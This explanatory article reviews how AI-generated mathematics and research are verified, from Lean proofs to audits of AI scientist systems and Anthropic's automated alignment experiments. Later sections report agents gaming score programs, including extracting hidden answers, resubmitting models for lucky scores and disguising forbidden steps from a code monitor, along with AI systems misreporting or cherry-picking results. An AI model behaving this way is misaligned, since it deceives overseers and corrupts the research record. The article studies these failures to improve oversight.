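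Each proof breaks F into waves with different frequencies k and adds up their contributions. Reversing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives by about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). The exponents add up to 1 + m − (m + 4) = −3, so each wave contributes at most about (1 + |k|)⁻³. The frequencies are pairs of whole numbers, and the number of pairs at distance r from zero grows roughly in proportion to r. The total therefore behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets an exponent of −4, so its total is also finite.

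The paper's arithmetic works, and this mismatch is no reason to think its inequality is false. The weaker version was enough for the Lean proof because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. But the Lean code is not evidence for the paper's inequality.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a step about pressure. The paper bounds a quantity using only the size of a velocity in a region, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that velocity changes from place to place. The paper's argument also relies on a published theorem about a family of operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead. Two mismatches in a paper of more than 120 pages don't show how far the proofs differ overall, and Bastounis and colleagues expect others.

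They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, one has been formally checked, and the other is an ordinary manuscript that still needs referees.

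AI could help with the comparison. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these two passages, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had already told it which passage worried them, and they call the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming.

They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may define a number that exists only if some equation has no solution, and deciding such questions is in general even harder than the halting problem, which is predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst possible texts, and it would also apply to a person following fixed rules. It does not show that ordinary papers are hard to translate, or rule out a translator that declines when unsure. Meta's textbooks are better evidence that current systems often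 fail.

### The Yang-Mills proof

Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem about it requires two proofs, one that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and one that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, in which a model finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October.

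OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, instead of publishing it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. An independent group of mathematicians that advises on such releases called for immediate publication. The group had earlier recommended that AI companies be more open about the models they use, the problems they attempt and the cost.

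The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. This was a sensible division of labour, since Lean had checked the logic but could not check whether the formalisation matched the problem.

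The physicists' part was still contentious. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" as a solution. A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but establishes too little about the limit. Woit says OpenAI's model proved weak existence. Arthur Jaffe, who sat on the committee, wrote the description with Edward Witten, who called the proof a "very important milestone". Witten's praise doesn't settle the matter, because a proof can be a milestone without meeting the official terms. More Lean code wouldn't settle it either, because the dispute is over which theorem the problem requires.

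Later in November the committee published the 1,147 pages, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, finds that the assessments of the Yang-Mills work mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He calls the assessments of OpenAI's more ambitious claims about particle physics highly incomplete. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups had already begun using AI agents to turn it into written explanations so they could study the proof. These explanations also need checking, because a translation out of Lean can be as unfaithful as a translation into it.

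### The dispute among mathematicians

Part of the dispute is about volume. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts for the October release. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Alex Townsend of Cornell University criticized it more mildly, saying OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

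Opinions on the writing vary. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. A smaller release in August drew similar complaints. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that one of those papers introduces its most interesting ideas deep in the text, as if they were obvious. He says the Lean proof gave him no understanding, but he is "in awe" and excited to see what else AI will teach researchers.

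Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten. It had disclosed even less in August, when it did not say how many attempts had failed (Willison, 2026).

A theorem with a valid Lean proof is true however many attempts failed, whereas a statistical test means less if researchers tried twenty ideas and reported one. But the failures matter a great deal for results that nobody has formalised. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model truly solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and that for 2% of the other 3,700 it writes a wrong proof that passes the company's own checks. The company would then announce 374 results, and 74 of them, about one in five, would be wrong. If Lean had confirmed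 42% of the announced results, all the errors would be among the remaining 217, and about a third of those would be wrong. Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Several mathematicians also suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, a formal proof could confirm the model's answers but could not show that the questions were worth asking.

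Enthusiasts think the critics overlook the scale of what has happened. Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who later joined the Yang-Mills committee, said that the October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier-Stokes proof. Quanta Magazine's column assumes that AI will eventually formalise all human mathematics.

Some proofs may now be too long for people to check without formal verification. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a triumph of human mathematics, because it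 rests on structures that people built. She also said that mathematicians need to know why a result is true. In September, 25 Fields medallists initiated a statement that similarly describes solving problems as a means to understanding and a poor substitute for it.

Readers can find results in a proof that a formal check would not reveal, as happened with a matrix-multiplication paper that OpenAI posted on 24 November. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed a second result inside the proof, a lower bound on the number of logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, but the paper's argument implies at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some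 positive constant a. Williams said the problem had been almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the bound, and Zamir was unsure whether anyone there had noticed it. The Lean formalisation covers only part of the paper and does not fully verify this bound. A separate preprint set out a version of the bound on 4 December but has not yet been peer reviewed.

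## Can reruns and logs expose unsound experiments?

Few experiments come with anything like a Lean proof, so a checker has to test them in other ways. The easiest is to rerun the same code on the same data. This can expose invented numbers and missing files, but a mistake in the code will usually produce the same wrong answer again.

In an independent repetition, other researchers write their own code from the published description and ideally collect new data. They can find bugs and lucky results that a rerun would reproduce. This takes more work than a rerun, and a disagreement doesn't show which study is wrong. If both teams rely on the same false assumption, they may agree on the wrong answer.

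Some claims need a physical test. A computer model might predict that a drug kills a bacterium, and every rerun would give the same prediction, but only a laboratory experiment can show whether the drug does. Even then, someone has to measure and interpret the outcome correctly.

### Rerunning the code behind AI-written papers

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five AI systems, including their own. Each system made three attempts at each of five computer engineering problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud servers. All five systems ran the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores on one problem depended on hardware speed, so the researchers compared scores only for the other four, which left 12 papers per system.

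The main score held up in all 12 papers by ScientistOne, the team's own system, and in 11 by DeepScientist, 9 by AI-Researcher and 5 each by AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist v2. In four of AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the paper gave the score of a different experiment. In one, the submitted program scored 22.79 at placing AI models on graphics processors, but the paper reported 25.39 from a side experiment. Another paper reported a score 4.7% below the true one, so some of these errors may come from carelessness rather than a search for flattering numbers.

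A failed rerun doesn't prove that the research was unsound. Five of AutoResearchClaw's fifteen programs crashed when the auditors ran them separately because helper files they needed were missing. Some scores also varied by 2–3% from run to run.

A successful rerun proves even less. DeepScientist's scores were nearly all reproducible, but a panel of AI judges found that the method section in 10 of its 15 papers described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code. People checked a sample of these verdicts. One AI-Researcher program raised its score by moving values between the columns of a table, which ruined the data, and rerunning it would only reproduce the inflated score.

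### A test for four hidden faults

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, chose easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training, picked flattering metrics, or reported only their best results.

They invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines the right label. The rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The AI scientist must develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

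To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made twenty versions of the task, from easy to extremely hard, and gave them random five-letter names. The systems had to choose four, seeing only each version's name and best previous score, which was higher for easier versions. Agent Laboratory seemed to ignore difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. AI Scientist v2 preferred easy versions. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when it could not see the earlier scores. However, only about a third of its research plans named any benchmark.

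To test for data leakage, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests something is wrong. Six of the forty runs scored above this limit, five of them by AI Scientist v2, which scored 100% three times. But neither system seems to have trained on the test data. Instead, they sometimes used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and their papers did not always disclose this.

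This test would miss some leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's twenty runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing scores about 50%, so leaked data could have raised its programs' scores without pushing them above the ceiling. Leakage is also common in human research. Ding and colleagues cite a review that documents it in seventeen scientific fields.

For the third fault, the systems could report two versions of accuracy. One gave extra weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues mislabelled selected test examples so that one version gave a lower score than the other. Neither system consistently chose the version with the higher score. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all twenty runs, including the ten in which its score was lower. AI Scientist v2 reported neither version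 in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

The clearest fault was selective reporting. Both systems use an AI model to pick the best of several experiments. Researchers normally make such choices with validation data and keep the test data for one final evaluation. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. This should not have affected the choice, but AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the reversal. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%.

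Developers could fix this fault by hiding the test scores from the model that makes the choice. The fault can occur without any intent to deceive, and nothing in the finished paper would reveal it.

### Twenty attempts and one success

Selective reporting can make a useless method look like a discovery. As in the weight-averaging example, an agent that independently tests twenty useless variants has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and the final paper may describe only the variant that passed. The paper's code would run, its numbers would match the log of the successful run, and its statistical test would be correct for a single attempt.

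| Useless variants tried | Chance of at least one "success" | Threshold per test that keeps this chance near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% |

The usual correction, in the last column, divides the 5% threshold by the number of attempts. A reader can apply it only if they know that number, which is in the agent's trace but often not in the paper. (Variants tested on the same data are not fully independent, so the true chance is usually somewhat lower than in the table.)

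Rerunning the winning variant on the same data would give the same success. On new data, a useless variant would pass only 5% of the time. The chance that the agent finds a false success that also passes on new data is about 0.64 × 0.05, or 3%.

AI makes it easier to try many variants of an analysis. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an analyst with an AI assistant can test a new statistical model in seconds instead of hours, and that the assistant keeps no record of earlier attempts unless the analyst sets one up. Some agents try to correct for these repeated attempts, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that their self-corrections give no statistical guarantee. It proposes selective replay to detect selective reporting and correct the statistics. A checker can make an agent repeat its whole search from the beginning, which is hardly possible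 with a person who remembers the first attempt.

### Reading the paper or reading the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs help an auditor. For each of the four faults, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. An AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone and then from the paper, code and logs.

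| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper, which is all that most human and AI reviewers work from. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the code and full logs of AI-generated research.

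The gain may be smaller in practice, especially for leakage. Few projects already contained leaked data or misused metrics, so Luo and colleagues added these faults by hand. They created leaks by changing the code and the logs, but they don't mention changing the paper, so an auditor with only the paper may have had nothing to find.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault, while catching 78% of those with it. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given fault, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the others, so only about 22% of its warnings would be right. That is accurate enough for deciding which projects an expert should look at, but not for rejecting a paper.

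Nobody seems to have repeated these controlled experiments on later systems, so the rates may not describe current agents. Meng and colleagues' audit, the closest thing to a follow-up, used a newer model and again found AI Scientist v2 reporting scores from the wrong experiment, but it did not isolate each fault as Luo and colleagues had.

### What developers release

An auditor can only read the records that developers keep and share. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues examined the full text of papers on 24 working systems, and the released code where they could find it. They found that 83% of the systems release code, but only 38% release the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can help someone repeat one run but does not show how many other runs the agent tried. Because the 38% counts systems that release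 either seeds or traces, the share that release full traces may be lower.

Only 38% of systems report any method of checking whether their ideas are new. Ding and colleagues found no system that reports an independent test of whether its novelty check works.

The survey ends with a checklist for reviewers. It covers five kinds of disclosure that Ding and colleagues measured and three that they only recommend.

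| What to disclose | Problem it could expose | Systems that disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | Hidden human work | 88% |
| Runnable code | Results that nobody can reproduce | 83% |
| Number of attempts and rule for choosing among them | Selective reporting | 67% |
| Seeds or traces | Results that nobody can reproduce | 38% |
| Method of checking novelty | Exaggerated claims of novelty | 38% |
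| Source and tuning of the baseline | Unfair comparison | Not measured |
| Whether the reviewer is separate from the author | System that approves its own work | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Biased choice of problem | Not measured |

Ding and colleagues require a trace to include the prompts, the tool calls, the model and its outputs, so a few selected screenshots would not count.

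Some of the percentages are uncertain. A second coder classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgments about released code and other files, but on only 60% of those about novelty checks and the selection of results, and 50% of those about how autonomous the systems were. The second coder read only abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so these figures may understate the first coder's reliability. With only 24 systems, reclassifying one changes a percentage by about four points. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code runs.

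Disclosure rules may not achieve much on their own. *Vibe Econometrics* cites an analysis of 5.2 million papers in which 70% of journals had a policy on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 disclosed it. Journals could more easily enforce a rule requiring traces, because an editor can check whether the files are there.

### Which checks are hardest to fool?

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard it is for an AI system to pass them without being right. Formal proof checkers rank highest, followed by tests that run the code, then physical experiments and simulators. Checks against cited sources come next, followed by scores that stand in for the real goal, then human experts. Weak signals such as logs or agreement between agents rank seventh, and a model's own opinion ranks last.

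The middle of this ranking is debatable because it places stand-in scores above human experts, even though the survey describes at length how AI systems learn to cheat on such scores. The ranking also does not show how much of a claim each check covers. Logs are second from the bottom, but they can expose selective reporting, which a rerun of the code would miss.

Few systems use a strong check to guide their research. Nine of the 24 use their results to choose what to do next. In seven of them the feedback is an internal score or something similar, and in an eighth the released material doesn't show that the feedback exists. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, uses a physical measurement to determine the next experiment.

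### Linking each claim to its evidence

Some developers try to prevent unsupported claims instead of looking for them afterwards. When ScientistOne drafts a paper, it tags each factual claim with a pointer to a line in a log, a score file or a source. A program checks that the tagged evidence exists and that the main score is correct. AI models then look for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system rewrites or deletes whatever it can't support.

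Checking claims against their sources seems to work well for facts that a computer can look up. All 337 references in ScientistOne's fifteen papers were real, while about 21% of DeepScientist's were not. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched the log line they cited, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. But one paper still described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although its code was a simple routing program that never called one.

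Meng and colleagues designed both ScientistOne and the audit, so it is not surprising that ScientistOne did best on the faults they had built it to avoid. They also had to rewrite large parts of AI Scientist v2 to make it attempt these problems, and they warn against comparing it with the other systems on two of the four checks. The audit also matches numbers to logs fairly loosely, allowing a difference of 5%. A claim of 83% accuracy would pass if the log recorded 80%, although three points can be the entire improvement a paper reports.

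A claim can also match its log and still come from a poor experiment. An automated reviewer rejected nine of ScientistOne's fifteen papers. One of its most common complaints about all five systems was that they had not compared their methods with published ones.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a similar system, XCIENTIST, and a subtler way for a claim to lose its support. An agent might plan to add a component to an existing model but instead replace part of the model with it. The score is real, but it no longer shows what the component adds. XCIENTIST links each idea to its code and results so that reviewers can spot such changes, but in its case studies, working out what each component contributed still required a separate check.

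These links do little good if the agent can ignore a failed check. In the study by Fei and colleagues, agents often noticed a serious flaw and reported the result anyway. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that accepts a claim, whether positive or negative, only after independent verification shows that the evidence supports it. Ding and colleagues cite a small experiment, EviBound, that suggests this kind of enforcement helps. An agent working from prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. Claims matched the verification results only when the software enforced the checks.

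Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted false claims into AI-written reports and asked AI auditors to find them and cite evidence from the trace. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's traces than with those of two other systems, one of which had left its records in a single unstructured folder. But in one case, a report left out a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which tends to inflate the score. All three auditors missed the omission. An auditor who only compared the report's sentences with the logs would find nothing false.

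### When the instrument gives the wrong answer

A laboratory experiment can expose errors that computation cannot, but only if someone interprets the result correctly. A-Lab, the robotic laboratory that reported dozens of new inorganic compounds in 2023, shows how that interpretation can go wrong. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

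Each crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks, which the software compares with expected patterns. Different crystals can have very similar patterns. For example, a new compound in which two metals alternate in a regular order may look much like a known compound in which the same metals occupy random positions. The software could therefore misidentify a real material that the robots made.

Remaking the compounds would not settle the later doubts about A-Lab's identifications, because the same software would probably interpret the same pattern the same way. A better check would be to take a different measurement, or to have an expert in crystal structures interpret the original data without seeing the software's answer.

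Even a correct identification would not show that a compound was new. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a correction, apparently to the A-Lab paper, in which "novel" compounds turned out to be new only to the prediction platform.

As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had found no verified case of an AI agent making a new discovery and confirming it experimentally without human help. Laboratory tests had supported several hypotheses from AI systems, including designs for small antibodies that bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus, but people had chosen the problems and carried out the physical experiments. One celebrated result repeated a finding that researchers at a laboratory had already made but not yet published.

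### Could agents do the checking?

If agents could reliably repeat published studies, they could check far more research than people can. They already seem to be good at the easiest version of this, which is reproducing a paper's results from its original code and data. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests this ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 case study of CORE-Bench, *Life after benchmark saturation*, whose title implies that the best agents now score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also gave agents the original code and data and, according to its title, found that they could reproduce the results.

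Agents have done much worse when they had to rebuild more of the study themselves. Ding and colleagues report that leading agents largely failed to reproduce the target results in LMR-Bench (2025), which covers research code for language models, and MLReplicate (May 2026), which covers machine-learning studies from start to finish. Newer models may do better, especially on LMR-Bench. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention reproducibility tests in which agents sometimes did worse than random guessing.

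When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the paper may be at fault. Ding and colleagues cite a project that tried to replicate eighteen published studies of language models and did not fully reproduce any whose code still ran. A checking agent would have to say whether it failed because of its own mistake, a missing file or a false claim.

Replication benchmarks don't measure well whether an agent can catch unsound experiments, because they usually treat the published result as the right answer. An agent that assumed every paper was correct and worked until its numbers matched could score highly. It would be useless or even harmful as a checker, because it would confirm false results.

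The wording of the request can push an agent in the same direction. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* warns that a senior researcher might tell an agent to make sure its results match the published ones, or a journal might ask it to verify that the published results reproduce. The agents in that study also had the original paper, so they had access to the published numbers. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, biased instructions strongly affected Claude Code's verdicts.

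A journal could avoid some of this by hiding the published numbers until the agent has submitted its own, then having an ordinary program compare the two. Agents could probably handle many routine reruns this way when authors supply their code and data. Before trusting agents to decide whether a study is sound, the journal should test them on good papers as well as papers with known faults.

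## Can a measured score tell good research from bad?

When a project aims to improve a number, a checker can measure the result instead of judging the paper. In two Anthropic experiments in 2026, Claude agents worked on problems in AI alignment, and a program scored their methods. The agents raised the scores quickly, but some did it with tricks that left the problem unsolved.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

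The first experiment, from April, concerns a problem that may arise once AI systems know more than their human supervisors. Researchers can't study this directly yet, so they have a small AI model teach a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this substitute, called weak-to-strong supervision.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, which makes it the weak teacher. They train the large model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. They also train a second copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

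PGR = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model gets 75% after learning from the teacher. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. The score is unstable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 62%, a change of one percentage point in the large model's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

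In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion weights and a student model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, trained models and sent predictions to a remote scoring program. The agents shared code and findings through a forum, and their workspaces did not contain the correct answers.

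The best method reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined agent time. The run cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days on the same task and reached 0.23.

This comparison favors the agents. The two people tuned four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many times as they liked and keep the best result. As Wen and colleagues concede, this turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, but luck can't explain most of the gain, because the same method also did well on a different task.

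### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

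Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so Anthropic may never have tried the 0.97 method at this scale.

Wen and colleagues suspect they set the trial up badly, because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two answers. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence either way. Still, they think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them, and a high score on those models and data can't show this.

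### How the agents gamed the score

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the code task, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked. These tricks produce accurate predictions, but they show nothing about how a weak teacher can train a strong student.

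Agents used other tricks to exploit the scoring program. They trained one method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. They also changed one prediction at a time and used the new score to work out whether each change was right.

The researchers had not predicted any of this. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Neither of Anthropic's accounts explains how the researchers found the tricks or estimates how many they missed.

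A second test set did not always expose methods that exploited patterns in the data. Each task had one that differed from the training data, such as competition problems for mathematics. In mathematics and code, some of these methods scored well on it too, apparently because the second set contained the same patterns.

Limiting the number of submissions did little unless the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. An agent can learn one hidden answer by comparing its score before and after a single change. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about, so a limit of fifty submissions would hardly have restricted them.

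Researchers would do better to let agents practise on one dataset and keep another hidden for the final score. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets for this reason.

### Nine agents with the same idea

The 0.97 came from a team whose agents each received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as starting with tools for inspecting a model's internals or with reweighting the data. In a second team, all nine agents started from the same prompt.

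To compare the teams, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy at each point in the run:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If eight agents work on one family and the ninth on another, the entropy is

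−(8/9) log₂(8/9) − (1/9) log₂(1/9) ≈ 0.50 bits.

It falls to zero when all nine work on the same family.

Entropy collapsed quickly in the team that shared a prompt, as its agents converged on a few families of methods such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team's score still reached almost three times the human baseline, but it rose more slowly than the other team's and finished lower.

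There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. The cause of the crowding is also uncertain, because the agents had the same model and prompt but could also read each other's results on the forum and copy whatever was working. The measure is coarse, since nine very different versions of self-training would count as no variety.

In the researchers' early trials, agents that followed a long list of specific ideas did much worse than agents with vague directions. Claude had written the list in advance, and self-training again dominated it.

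### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment with stronger safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

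The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract answers as the April agents had. An AI monitor read each method's code before it ran. Each kind of misbehaviour also had a held-out benchmark, a further test whose data and scores were hidden from the agents.

The main score resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect result. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how far training had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. An agent therefore can't ignore the hardest benchmark, because a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero. An ordinary average would give it 53%.

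| Misbehaviour | Safety gap closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of attacks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
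| Violating privacy | 57% | A different regulation |
| Seeking power | 41% | Different games |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who press a false premise over several turns |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

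Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents learned from repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

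The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but this compares the average winner of several long searches with the average of six untested ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

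Different starting points helped less than they had in April. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams on jailbreaks whose five agents each started from a different human idea, seven teams whose agents shared one human idea, and seven teams with no human idea. Teams with different ideas started at an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. All three groups ended near 0.4 bits, and the teams with no human ideas finished with the highest scores. This comparison used more teams than the April one, but on a different problem. Its starting points were detailed proposals, which had also done badly in the April trials.

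### Did the monitor catch the cheating?

After each run, AI monitors read the full traces and looked for cheating. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step so that the code monitor would approve it. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported method.

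The true rate could be higher, because Chen and colleagues do not report testing the monitors on known examples of cheating to see how many they would miss. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitors caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention it in its written reasoning, though later models might not.

Cheating is hard to spot in a long trace. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a collection of 169 research runs by other models. The median run contained 264 commands and over a million characters of text, but only one command that gamed the score.

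Cheating is also much more common in some settings. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports on a series of agents that rewrote their own software, with a score deciding which versions survived. The researchers counted reward hacking on 38 programming tests of a kind not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last one tested. The decline is encouraging because the selection score did not measure cheating, but the final rate is still high.

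### What the held-out tests establish

A method that memorised the practice benchmarks would probably fail a held-out one, so passing is evidence of a real change in the model's behaviour. But Chen and colleagues chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the practice ones. The deception result covers only lying under pressure, and a fix for that may not work when a model lies because someone instructs it to.

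A method that generalises badly can also score well on a single held-out benchmark. To see what happens with a narrower target, Chen and colleagues had one team improve performance on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the problem of models obeying instructions hidden in data. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, making the model worse on the second. Yet it closed 69.4% on the held-out benchmark from the main experiment, so anyone who looked only at that result would have concluded that the method worked well in general.

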